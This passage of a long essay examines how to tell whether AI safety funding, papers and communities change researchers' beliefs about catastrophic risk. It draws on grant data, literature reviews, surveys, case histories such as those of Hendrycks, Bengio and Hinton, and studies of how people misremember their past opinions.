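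The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, opened a similar fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) welcomed researchers from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". The fund received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Assessors shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, including projects from economics, mathematics and cognitive science, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Assessors judged the first applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team, none of which concerns what applicants believed about catastrophe before or after they applied.

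The Alignment Project's assessors had no stated preference for people with a particular outlook, which is fair to applicants and makes the project a more promising place to look for converts than the AI Fellowship. Its grantees were still a mixture. Two of the economists, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, brought methods from the study of incentives to the control of AI. Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. Bengio had no public record of alarm about AI when he received a grant in 2017, but he had been warning publicly about it for years by the time LawZero received this one.

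Some calls for proposals are clearer about their purpose. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, due in January 2026, asked for projects to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, in those words. Applicants knew its purpose, but a person can agree to work on reducing a risk they privately consider small.

### Changed topics and missing relationships

A grant can change what researchers study within months without changing their beliefs. What they study after the grant ends is a slightly better guide to their beliefs than what they study during it, but still a rough one. A student who took the money to work on how image classifiers fail on unfamiliar pictures, and never found the failures alarming, may go back to medical imaging. But a student who was frightened by the failures might do the same because they couldn't get another grant.

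Public grant records have also become less informative about who knew whom. Open Philanthropy used to disclose relevant personal relationships when it wrote about a grant, and such disclosures revealed its ties to four of the six people who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it generally stopped publishing them in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones from its website. It had concluded that some public disclosures intruded needlessly on people's privacy, though staff still had to report relationships internally before a grant was approved. Nearly a year earlier, it had also stopped writing in depth about most grants by default, according to its post *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*.

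The privacy argument is reasonable, but the change could cause more people who were already concerned to be counted as converts. In the invented group of 100 entrants, two thirds of those with prior concern left a dated trace of it, and the observer counted 30 converts instead of 15. If the loss of disclosures reduced that share to three fifths, the observer would count 33. A historian comparing 2015 entrants with 2019 entrants might conclude that the field had become better at changing minds, when a funder had only changed its website. Old copies of web pages may recover some of the missing disclosures, but not those that Open Philanthropy never published.

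Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many team members are involved in, or have close personal ties to, communities that benefit from its grants. An observer who can't see those ties will sometimes mistake someone long connected to the field for a newcomer.

### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

The best way to learn what a grant does to people is to compare applicants who only just won one with applicants who only just missed. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Suppose reviewers score each application out of 100 and fund everything that scores 70 or more. An applicant with 71 and one with 69 are probably much alike in talent, ambition and prior concern, and a slightly more generous reviewer could have reversed their fortunes. If the winners later turn out to be more worried, the grant is the likeliest reason:

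effect of winning = share later worried just above the line − share later worried just below it

Comparing applicants who scored just above and just below the funding cutoff avoids much of the selection problem that spoils a comparison between fellows and other students. The reviewers' preference for interested applicants does not bias this comparison, provided that it affects scores smoothly and nobody adjusts a score to get a favourite over the cutoff. The comparison fails if, for example, a reviewer raises a worried student from 69 to 70 because the student seems to care.

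The 2015 round happened to allow a promising comparison. About eight of the 37 funded projects were below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, and its money lowered the line to include them. Those eight could be compared with the next eight on the list, but only by the organisations that hold the rejected proposals, because Open Philanthropy cannot share them. Some strong applicants had also withdrawn between rounds, and some of the eight might have won money anyway if the panel had cut other grants. With groups of eight, one person's change of mind would move the result by 12.5 percentage points.

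The AI Fellowship would give larger groups, but they would still be small. If an investigator compared all 41 fellows with the 41 students who came closest to joining them, and half of the unsuccessful students later voiced worry, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 22 percentage points. The real margin would be wider, because some fellows must have been well above the selection cutoff and would not belong in a comparison of near-equals. The Alignment Project has 60 funded proposals and 41 others on its shortlist, which gives a margin of about 20 points on the same assumptions. Pooling several programmes would narrow the margin, if the funders cooperated.

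An investigator would need the following data:

- the complete list of applicants, with the reviewers' original scores, the line and the final decisions;
- each applicant's view of catastrophic risk before the decision, given on a form that reviewers never see;
- later statements and research topics for both groups, collected with equal effort and judged by people who don't know who won;
- any similar funding that the unsuccessful applicants found elsewhere.

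The form would be easy to add to a new call. Researchers could also survey both groups confidentially some years later, preferably without the funder's involvement, because a winner who hopes for another grant has a reason to sound worried. Rejected applicants would have to answer too, and some may be reluctant to help an organisation that turned them down.

When rejected applicants find money elsewhere, comparing them with grant winners understates the effect of funding. Suppose the winners are 15 percentage points more likely to be worried than the narrow losers, but a quarter of those losers found equivalent money elsewhere. The grant decision then changed whether someone was funded for only three quarters of the people near the cutoff, so the estimated effect of being funded is 15 divided by 0.75, or 20 points.

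Even a perfect comparison of this kind would measure the effect of funding, not of framing. Winners and losers all read the same call and were interested enough to apply. If the engineering problems had already made half of each group worried, the comparison would find no difference even though the framing had worked. A large difference could equally come from something the money paid for, such as the gatherings that Open Philanthropy held for its fellows once or twice a year, where a student interested in image classifiers might spend a weekend with people who feared extinction. The comparison would also miss any researcher who read the call, became alarmed and never applied.

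## What first publications show

Published papers are much easier to get than lists of rejected grant applicants. Almost every researcher has a dated series of them, and most papers open by explaining why the work is worth doing. One way to look for converts is therefore to read each person's papers in order. If someone's first safety paper is about ordinary reliability and a later one discusses human extinction, that could be a sign that they changed their mind in between.

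### How the test would work

Suppose a researcher publishes a paper in 2017 about image classifiers that fail on blurred photographs, and justifies it by mentioning self-driving cars. In 2022 the same researcher publishes a paper about AI systems escaping human control. An investigator applying the test would:

1. find the researcher's first safety paper;
2. record its topic and the reason the authors gave for working on it;
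3. record the same things for every later paper;
4. date the change of mind by the first paper that treats catastrophe as a serious possibility.

This researcher would go down as a convert, with the change somewhere between 2017 and 2022. All four steps can go wrong.

Finding a researcher's first safety paper requires a rule about what counts as safety research, and reasonable people use very different rules. Even a familiar paper can be hard to date. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel first posted their paper on detecting inputs that a classifier gets wrong or that are unlike any it has seen in October 2016. It belongs to a 2017 conference, but *AI Safety for Everyone*, a literature review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), lists it under 2018. A two-year error is serious because the test depends on the order of events.

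A paper's introduction is a poor guide to why its authors did the work, because they write it to satisfy reviewers. Someone who worries about both car crashes and extinction will naturally mention the car crashes. Hendrycks admitted in 2021 that he had left existential risk implicit in one paper for this reason. Most papers also have several authors, whose motives may differ.

Later papers cause a subtler problem, because only people who stay in the field write them. Suppose 100 researchers each publish one reliability paper. Twenty are worried about catastrophe, 80 are not, and nobody changes their mind. Fifteen of the worried researchers stay in safety and eventually write about catastrophe, while ten of the unworried stay and never write about it. The investigator needs a later paper for comparison, so only these 25 people can be tested, and 15 of them (60%) would wrongly look like converts.

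A paper about losing control of AI shows only that its author was willing to publish on the subject by then, and the author may have started worrying years earlier. If Anthropic's co-founders are right that researchers felt unable to discuss powerful AI seriously until about 2022, many researchers' papers would seem to change around then, whether or not their beliefs had changed.

Papers also rarely contain explicit dismissals of extinction risk that would show a researcher started out unworried, because someone writing about blurred photographs has no reason to mention extinction.

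### A database that sorts papers by motive

In 2020 Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel published a bibliographic database of research on the safety of transformative AI, which looks like a convenient source of first safety papers. They aimed to include nearly all the conventional research that 17 safety-focused organisations had produced from 2016 to 2020. This came to about 360 items, including work on forecasting and governance. About 570 more items covered earlier years, blog posts and other organisations less completely.

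To qualify, a work had to be directly motivated by the challenge of getting good outcomes from transformative AI and contribute substantially to meeting it. Riedel and Deibel left out papers that someone would probably have written even if nobody were concerned about the safety of transformative AI. A paper could qualify without mentioning transformative AI, because the two wanted to find and support researchers at institutions where colleagues would have thought the subject too weird.

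This was a sensible policy for a database meant partly to help donors. It also means that two people who knew the literature well, unlike the investigator in the tempting test, did not treat an author's silence about transformative AI as a lack of interest in it.

The database would also be a bad place to look for converts. Someone who starts out unworried will probably write a first paper that has no particular connection with transformative AI, and Riedel and Deibel's rule excludes such papers. That person enters the database only later, when their work has moved closer to the subject, and may then look as though they had been concerned from the start.

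Publication dates can also be misleading here. Riedel and Deibel dated a paper by its first appearance, but switched to the formal publication date once a journal or conference published it. One paper on decision theory, available since at least 2017, was therefore counted as a 2020 paper. Some researchers may also have been moving away from papers altogether. The number of technical papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, while a count that included blog posts rose from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall and suspected that they had missed recent papers. But MIRI had by then stopped publishing its research by default, so a list of papers was already a poor record of the work of some of the most worried people in the field.

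### The argument over Hendrycks's robustness papers

Jacob Steinhardt, one of Hendrycks's doctoral supervisors, found it odd that the database included AugMix, a 2019 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, but not another paper Hendrycks first-authored that year, about how common kinds of image corruption affect classifiers. The missing paper had four times as many citations and would easily have topped the list for 2019. Steinhardt thought the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind, one of the 17 organisations.

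Riedel added the missing paper for the time being, but expected to drop it at the next review because its motivation was too near-term. Riedel thought somebody would have done this work even if the safety of transformative AI motivated no research. Steinhardt agreed that similar papers would probably have appeared within three years, but considered the standard unreasonable because most of the database's papers from DeepMind and CHAI, an AI safety centre at Berkeley, would also fail it. Riedel was willing to drop most of the comparable DeepMind papers as well.

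By motivation, Riedel meant whatever makes a topic stand out from the others that people could study, and in particular whether it was unusually likely to lead to results about transformative AI. Riedel had to explain that this had nothing to do with an author's altruism or with what Hendrycks cared about. On this definition, a researcher who worries about extinction can write a paper with a near-term motivation, and a paper can qualify even if its author finds the idea of extinction absurd. Riedel expressly warned against treating the database's classifications as a record of belief.

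Steinhardt also objected more generally that people who try to judge motive end up relying on an organisation's name. His example was verification, which here means proving mathematically that a neural network will behave within certain limits. If a small group at MIRI had worked on verification and made little impression on other academics, Steinhardt was confident that the database would have included their papers. Yet it left out an early paper by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter that helped get many other researchers working on the same problem.

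Riedel agreed that this kind of bias could occur. MIRI's researchers would probably explain how their work related to transformative AI, which would help a non-specialist see the connection, though they might also overstate it. Given such inconsistencies, Riedel preferred to leave out both kinds of paper, partly because the compilers had limited time for a side project and neither had the technical expertise to judge which papers were notable.

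Steinhardt acknowledged that he was not neutral, because he had worked with some of the young researchers whose papers were missing. His objection is still a good one, and it matters more for identifying conversions than it did for the database. A coder who sees MIRI's name on a technical paper will tend to assume that the author fears a catastrophe. If the same paper comes from an ordinary university department, the coder will tend to assume that the author does not, and will then record a conversion when the researcher eventually mentions extinction.

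### How Hendrycks came to AI safety

By 2023 Hendrycks was clearly worried about AI. He ran the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published that year's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He told Time that an international AI arms race would have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity.

Judged only by his papers, he would look like a typical convert, a robustness researcher who became frightened after about five years of engineering work. He wrote about unfamiliar inputs in 2016 and corrupted images in 2019. In June 2022 he and a colleague released *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which names existential risk in its title.

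Hendrycks's route into the field suggests a different order. According to *The Prophet from Missouri* (2025), a profile on a personal blog, he encountered effective altruism at the University of Chicago, which he entered in 2014. He took part in 80,000 Hours, a career advice programme linked to the movement. An adviser he met there urged him to go into AI, arguing that safety work could greatly reduce existential risk. Hendrycks has also said that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* influenced his decision.

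The blog is a weak source. It describes a score of 43.9% on a four-option multiple-choice test as barely better than guessing, which would score 25%. The story of the career advice appears to go back to Scharfenberg's *Dan Hendrycks wants to save us from an AI catastrophe*, a profile that the Boston Globe published on 6 July 2023. It is a better source than an anonymous retelling, but it appeared several years after the events, when Hendrycks was already famous for warning about extinction.

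If the story is right, an explicit argument about existential risk led Hendrycks to AI safety, and at least some of his robustness papers came afterwards. The 2019 paper that Riedel expected to drop is the safest example, because Hendrycks had left Chicago by the time it appeared. The 2016 paper is less certain, because he was still an undergraduate then and could have received the advice before or after it. In either case, the tempting test would date his concern several years too late and attribute it to the wrong cause.

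Looking beyond the papers would have helped only a little. The World Economic Forum's short biography, *Dan Hendrycks*, lists his Open Philanthropy fellowship alongside his robustness benchmarks, but he won the fellowship in 2020, after the disputed paper. A list of effective altruists might also have missed him, because he has consistently denied belonging to the movement, although he credits it with steering him towards AI safety.

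Ethan Perez, a research scientist at Anthropic, seems to have followed a similar path. 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez* reports that as an undergraduate he found the organisation's list of the world's most pressing problems, then read *Superintelligence* and found its argument about AI's long-term effects compelling. He had been considering work on self-driving cars, but chose AI safety after one-to-one sessions with 80,000 Hours, and later wrote a doctoral thesis on fixing undesirable behaviour in AI models. A coder who knew only the thesis topic would have no reason to suspect this history. The organisation is advertising its own success, so it may exaggerate how much its advice mattered, but it has less reason to misstate whether he read the book before starting his research.

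We can't tell from two cases how common this pattern is, especially since both men became prominent enough for someone to write about how they started. But the tempting test would count both as converts, even though, according to these accounts, they entered the field because they were already afraid.

### What the large literature studies add

A big enough sample might make individual mistakes matter less. Two studies from 2025, one covering hundreds of papers and the other thousands, are informative about what researchers publish and with whom.

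Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted to know whether AI safety is as preoccupied with existential risk as people often assume. On 1 November 2023 they finished searching two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search produced 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They kept 383 papers after excluding those that were not mainly about AI, those that were too specific to one application, and those whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms.

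Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example classifiers that learn from wrongly labelled data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as systems that interfere with their own reward signal, and included the papers that discuss existential risk directly. They concluded that AI safety is much broader than the debate about extinction, and that it continues the safety engineering of fields such as aviation.

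The review is good evidence about topics but much weaker evidence about authors' motives, because the reviewers could record only the reasons that authors chose to give. They also left out most preprints and all discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where worried researchers can write for readers who take the worry seriously. The review could therefore find ordinary engineering motives throughout the field even if many authors were privately afraid.

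Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chose two highly cited papers to represent each type of risk. Hendrycks is first author of both papers for noise and outliers, the largest and most down-to-earth type. One is the 2019 paper that Riedel thought too near-term for a database about transformative AI. Riedel's judgement and this classification are both fair, but neither would lead anyone to guess that Hendrycks would soon be running an organisation devoted to the risk of extinction.

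The other study concerns the people who wrote the papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined the division between AI safety and AI ethics, by which they meant research on present harms such as social bias. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and filtered them with 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper received a score:

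safety score = safety keywords matched / all safety and ethics keywords matched

A score of 1 meant a paper was purely about safety, and 0 meant it was purely about ethics. Safety papers made up 44.6% of the total, ethics papers 45.9%, and mixed papers 9.5%.

Roytburg and Miller then scored authors in the same way and looked at who had co-written papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers, presumably lower because these figures count collaborations with authors who publish on both subjects. Links between the camps also depended heavily on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, though shuffling the labels at random still gave 52.9%.

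Someone who takes up safety research will mostly write papers with other safety researchers, and so has plenty of opportunity to hear their arguments about catastrophe and perhaps be converted. But Roytburg and Miller's network is little help in studying newcomers' first colleagues, because they dropped everyone with only one paper in the collection. That removed 78% of the authors and left 4,564. The collection also begins in 2020, four years after the engineering framing appeared in its purest form.

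Removing the single-paper authors also affects the labels. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had published on both safety and ethics, at least by the keyword count. Subtracting this group from the full list leaves the single-paper authors, of whom only about 9% counted as mixed. An author can therefore look like a pure safety researcher because they have not published much yet. Someone labeled a pure safety researcher may also have no interest in catastrophe, since reward hacking is one of the safety keywords.

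The two studies give different accounts of where the field came from. Roytburg and Miller trace it to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and credit "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) with turning their fears into a technical agenda. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh place it in a long tradition of making aircraft, medicines and computer systems safe. Each pair searched in a way that suited its account. Roytburg and Miller took their safety keywords from surveys that build on the five problems in the 2016 paper, while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search for "robust" also brings in statisticians with no connection to Yudkowsky's concerns. The share of apparent converts in a sample of entrants could therefore differ greatly depending on which study the sample came from.

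### Old work under a new name

A researcher can also appear to enter AI safety by changing only how they describe their work. When a field becomes fashionable, people start using its name for things they were already doing.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point to a likely example. "Mechanistic interpretability", the study of how a neural network's inner parts produce its decisions, has recently become a prominent term in AI safety. But researchers have been trying to look inside these networks since deep learning took off, often under the name "explainable AI". Someone who did this in 2016 to make image classifiers easier to trust could do much the same work in 2023 and call it safety research, and a keyword search would count them as a newcomer.

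Researchers can have innocent reasons for relabelling their work. The new name may describe it better, or a journal may ask for it. Others can also relabel a paper without its author doing anything. Steinhardt argued that the database should include the earliest papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. In a 2025 review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use a 2015 paper on the subject to represent one of their eight types of risk. The paper's authors therefore count as safety researchers there for work that came out before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

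Relabelling affects the count of converts in two ways. Some relabelled researchers will never worry about catastrophe, and they make the framing look better at recruiting people than it was. Others will start to worry at about the time they adopt the new name, but for other reasons, such as using a powerful chatbot. Safety research will seem to have alarmed them, though they had done that research for years without worrying.

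An investigator can partly check for relabelling by setting aside titles and abstracts and comparing the papers a researcher wrote before and after supposedly entering the field. If they use the same methods and data and cite mostly the same earlier work, only the label has changed. A real change of topic should show up in the experiments. This check can't settle what the researcher believed, but it can keep the investigator from looking for the cause of a conversion at a date when little changed for the researcher.

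### A stronger test

Papers are more useful when read alongside other things the same person wrote or said. The introduction to a doctoral thesis usually has one author and no strict page limit, so the student has more room to explain what drew them to the subject. At a talk, someone in the audience may ask the question that the paper left unanswered. Forum posts can be franker than either, but they are mainly available for people who already spend time on forums.

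The sample of early readers outlined for "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would also work here. An assistant would collect the documents, record when each first became public, and remove names, employers, dates and acknowledgements so that the coders wouldn't know what each author came to believe. The coders would read the documents in random order. Removing employers also deals with much of Steinhardt's objection, because coders can't rely on MIRI's name if they don't see it.

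For each document, the coders would separately record the topic, the reason given for the work, and any view the author expressed about catastrophe. They would use different codes for authors who didn't mention catastrophe and authors who dismissed it.

At least two people should code each document independently, and simple agreement between them is not enough. Suppose that each coder marks 80% of documents as not mentioning catastrophe, and that they agree about 90% of the documents. That sounds impressive, but they would agree about 68% of the time if they assigned the same proportions at random (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, allows for this:

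kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the coders' agreement comes to 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. If they agreed much less than that, the investigator would have to define the codes more clearly before counting anyone.

Comparisons over time should use the same kind of document where possible. If a 2018 conference paper doesn't mention extinction and a 2022 forum post discusses it, the author may only have been writing for different readers. Comparing two conference papers is fairer, and comparing two forum posts is fairer still, because forum readers' tolerance for the subject probably changed less over those years than conference reviewers' did.

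A language model could code far more documents than people could. Roytburg and Miller used one to filter the papers they studied, and tested their keywords against 225 hand-labelled examples. But a model may recognise a well-known paper even with the names removed, and may have read what its author said afterwards. Investigators would need to compare its coding with that of people who don't recognise the text, to check whether the model finds more early concern in the work of people who later became famous for worrying.

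The stronger test would classify many people as unknown. Hendrycks might well be one of them if the search found nothing from before 2019 except robustness papers. Classifying him as unknown would then be more accurate than recording a conversion in 2022.

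## What entrants remember about how they came in

Asking researchers how they came to AI safety takes much less guesswork than working it out from their papers. Someone who worried in 2014 and never wrote it down can say so. But the answers usually come years later, from people who know how things turned out.

### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were working on the long-term future of humanity or considering doing so. Eli Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Open Philanthropy wanted to learn what had brought them in and what had helped them, so that it could make better grants.

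The survey was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy staff asked well-connected advisers in technical AI safety, biosecurity and several other fields to name people with unusually promising careers who had come to their notice since mid-2017. As a rough standard, an adviser should be willing to give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person in the field. Nominees also had to know effective altruism, or someone in the community, well enough not to find the questions strange. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, offered each of them $200, and received 217 replies, a very high response rate for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours.

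Respondents were asked for their "origin story" in a paragraph or two and, in a separate question, how they had first learned about effective altruism or related ideas, including Bostrom's work on existential risk and the "rationalist" community around Yudkowsky's writing. Rose read the answers and tagged each respondent with up to three sources of that first contact.

The median respondent first came across these ideas at age 20, in about 2015. More than a quarter were 18 or younger. The most common source was a friend, partner or other personal contact, at roughly 26%, and another person played some part in 79 of the 217 cases. Other sources included the 80,000 Hours website, the philosopher Peter Singer's work, student groups, the LessWrong forum and Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction. About 4% first heard of the ideas in a class, nearly always a philosophy class. Open Philanthropy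 found one person who had heard of them in a computer science class.

Bostrom's work introduced fewer people than classes did, which surprised Rose. Yet his writings were among the strongest influences that respondents said had increased the good they expected to do. Someone may first hear of the subject from a friend and be persuaded by a book two years later, so a table of first contacts is a poor guide to what changed people's minds.

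Among respondents who gave their age, the median year for first meeting these ideas was 2015. At least half of them had therefore met the ideas before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in June 2016, so the paper can't have introduced them to the subject. It might still have convinced some of them, because a student can hear about superintelligence at 20 and think it silly until 26.

The question about first contact can also hide the route that matters here. A researcher might have taken up reward hacking in 2017 as a technical puzzle, then learned about effective altruism from a colleague. Rose would have tagged that respondent "personal contact", and the engineering problem would not appear in the table.

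Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, grouped respondents by the work they seemed likely to do. The groups included technical AI safety, AI policy, other AI work, general government policy, global priorities research, and building the movement itself. Many respondents were young and went into a group for people whose plans were unclear. About 15% had a clear interest in more than one area, and Rose assigned them by judgement, so any count of the technical researchers is partly a matter of opinion. The published results on first contact combine all the groups, so they can't be used to tell whether technical researchers came in by a different route from community organisers.

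Even a separate table for technical researchers couldn't give a rate of conversion among ordinary machine learning researchers, because advisers chose the respondents partly for their connection with the movement. Suppose that 100 safety researchers arrived worried and 100 others became worried through their work. If the advisers knew 60 of the first group and 10 of the second, converts would make up 14% of the people surveyed and 50% of the people who existed. (These numbers are invented, but the direction of the error is not in much doubt.)

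Rose describes the survey as mainly data about success stories, with very little on people who started towards this kind of work and turned away. The survey would also have missed most people who entered in 2018 or 2019, because a typical respondent took two to four years to become known to the advisers.

### Joining before believing

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how the field develops and passes on its ideas. Ahmed had presented the research while it was in progress, in a talk at Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre.

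Ahmed and colleagues treated AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: building a community through web forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, publishing safety research, and running prize competitions. They concluded that these activities reinforce one another, and that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one community. Its members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence how others think about AI.

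The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who is interested in the ethics of the technology and wants to meet like-minded people. The student joins a campus organisation, reads *Superintelligence* there, and finds forums that debate the future of AI. The student decides on a career reducing risks from AI only after this, and takes a job building language models. Finally, the student spends spare time reading papers on how to make those models safer.

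In this story the student joins before believing, like many of the anti-abortion activists Ziad Munson studied. The technical papers can't have converted the student, who chose the career before reading them.

The student in Ahmed and colleagues' example is a composite. They thought the example was close to a very real path, but they did not count how many people had followed it. A study of a community's practices, like theirs, can show how a newcomer might absorb the community's beliefs, but not how often this happens. The imagined student was also already looking for people who cared about the ethics of AI, so selection had begun before the first meeting. Anyone who studies entrants through the forums will also tend to miss researchers who have never visited one, such as someone who works on image corruption in an ordinary department.

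It also matters a little that the paper appeared in a special issue critical of the AI industry. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a complaint from the issue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can say in their own publications. Critics may notice habits that insiders take for granted. They may also be more inclined to attribute people's beliefs to the company they keep than to the arguments they have read, and the paper's evidence can't separate the two influences.

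### Researchers who changed their minds in public

Some prominent researchers came to AI safety from mainstream computer science, with no known early tie to effective altruism. Their accounts are worth examining only where there are dated statements from before and after the change to compare.

Yoshua Bengio has the clearest record. He was unalarmed in his *Popular Science* interview of January 2015 and publicly alarmed by July 2023. In an August 2023 essay on his website, he credited the change largely to ChatGPT and GPT-4. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but now thought it would probably take 5 to 20 years.

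He had encountered the engineering framing by then, having signed the 2015 open letter and received a grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017, but for years neither seems to have worried him much. They may have made him quicker to see what ChatGPT implied, but he is a poor example of someone converted by the framing alone.

Geoffrey Hinton's case differs because he had described the problem of control years before he changed his mind about timing. In 2015 he told *The New Yorker* that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, but he didn't expect the problem to arise before about 2070. In May 2023, as he left Google, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. He attributed the change to the performance of recent systems and to his own argument that many copies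 of a digital network can share whatever each of them learns, which people cannot do.

Whether Hinton counts as a convert therefore depends on what serious worry means. He was arguably already concerned in 2015 if it means thinking the outcome could be very bad, but he changed his mind if it means thinking the problem is worth working on now.

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, is harder to classify. In November 2022 he and Ben Edelman published an essay arguing that AI would change the world but was unlikely to take it over by out-planning humanity. He later joined OpenAI and worked on safety. In a January 2025 essay he wrote that AI safety would not solve itself, but also that humanity could survive a superintelligence with the wrong goals. He had entered the field and took its problems seriously, but his view of AI takeover had changed much less, if at all. Coding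 his new job as a sign of conversion would therefore go beyond what he claimed.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can fool machine learning systems, and Samuel Bowman, who specializes in language models, both moved to Anthropic after establishing themselves elsewhere. Both are possible converts, but neither should count as one until someone finds a dated record of him dismissing the danger.

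Neither Bengio nor Hinton credited work on side effects, reward hacking or any of the other 2016 problems with changing his mind. The framing may still have converted others. Bengio and Hinton had led the field for decades and didn't need a safety benchmark to make a career, so they were not the people it was most likely to convert. Journalists also sought them out because they were famous and had changed their minds. Doctoral students who began working on safe exploration in 2018 and slowly grew uneasy would be a better test, but nobody has asked to interview them.

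### How memory hides a conversion

Dated statements from before the change matter because people are bad at remembering what they used to think. In 1973 the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman published an experiment on this, which Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe in detail in *Telling More Than We Can Know*.

Goethals and Reckman first asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing, the practice of sending children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration. A week or two later they invited students to discuss busing in small groups. Each group had three students who were all for it or all against it, and a fourth who was secretly working for the experimenters. The fourth student came with persuasive arguments against the others' view and kept making them.

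Students who had opposed busing became much less opposed, and most of those who had favoured it came to oppose it. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original opinion, and reminded them that their answers would be checked against the first questionnaire.

Students in a control group remembered their opinions accurately, but those who had been through the discussion did not. Those who had originally favoured busing recalled, on average, having opposed it, and more strongly than the original opponents remembered opposing it. None of them reported that the discussion had changed their position, and most said it had broadened their awareness of the issues or supported what they already thought.

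A researcher persuaded by a year's work on reward hacking could misremember having been concerned all along. Asked later, they might sincerely say that the work had sharpened a worry they had always had. An interviewer would then record them as already concerned, and their conversion would go uncounted.

The experiment covered only a few weeks, and its subjects were teenagers who may not have cared much about busing. Gregory Markus's 1986 study is closer to the case of researchers looking back over a career. In interviews, 898 parents and 1,135 of their children gave their political views in 1973 and again in 1982, when they also tried to recall their earlier answers. According to PsyBlog's *Commitment and Self-Consistency Bias In Psychology*, only about a third recalled a position correctly, and about another third were wrong by three or more points on a seven-point scale.

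People tended to remember their old views as closer to their present ones, whereas forgetting alone would have scattered the errors in both directions. Someone who had supported legal marijuana in 1973 and turned against it by 1982 would typically recall having supported it less than they had. Markus found that people remembered their views more accurately on issues they felt strongly about, so a researcher who had publicly ridiculed the paperclip machine would probably remember doing so. But most machine learning researchers whom Open Philanthropy interviewed in 2016 had spent little time on the subject, and vague views like theirs are the easiest to misremember.

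For *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) chose 128 undergraduates who had clear beliefs about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Seven to eleven weeks later, each student read a one-sided review of the research, either for or against. Students whose review contradicted their belief were more likely to change it, and their memories of the original belief shifted towards the new one. The task was more like reading a technical paper than arguing in a group, so a calm summary of evidence can distort people's memory of an earlier view even when nobody is pressuring them.

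### How large the error could be

*Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?* (Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001) summarises a study by Richard Niemi and two colleagues, who used a national survey that had asked the same Americans about their party in 1972 and 1976. About 22% had changed. Of those, 91% reported that they had not. Of those who had not changed, 96% reported this correctly, and the other 4% remembered a change that the survey had not recorded.

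Applied to the invented group of entrants, those rates would be devastating. Sixty people in that group are worried after five years, and 15 of them are converts. Suppose an interviewer asks all 60 whether they became worried only after entering the field:

recalled conversions = (0.09 × 15) + (0.04 × 45) ≈ 1.4 + 1.8 ≈ 3

The interviewer would find about three converts, more than half of them people who had been worried all along. The observer who relied on dated traces counted 30. The interviews give too low a number and the dated traces too high a one, both by a wide margin.

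The figure of three is only a rough estimate, because changing one's mind about extinction is probably more memorable than drifting from one political party to another, and some of Niemi's apparent switchers may just have answered carelessly in one of the two years. Still, if even half of the 15 converts misremembered, interviews alone would miss seven or eight of them.

The same doubt applies to the origin stories from 2020, because the typical respondent was looking back about five years. Some who wrote that they had cared about the long-term future ever since reading Bostrom may well have been indifferent at first.

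### The appeal of a conversion story

People can also remember more change than there was. The psychologist Michael Ross argued that we reconstruct an old opinion rather than retrieve it, starting from our present opinion and adjusting it for how we think we are likely to have changed. We usually assume we haven't changed much, so we remember our old opinion as close to our present one, but when we expect a change, we add one to the memory.

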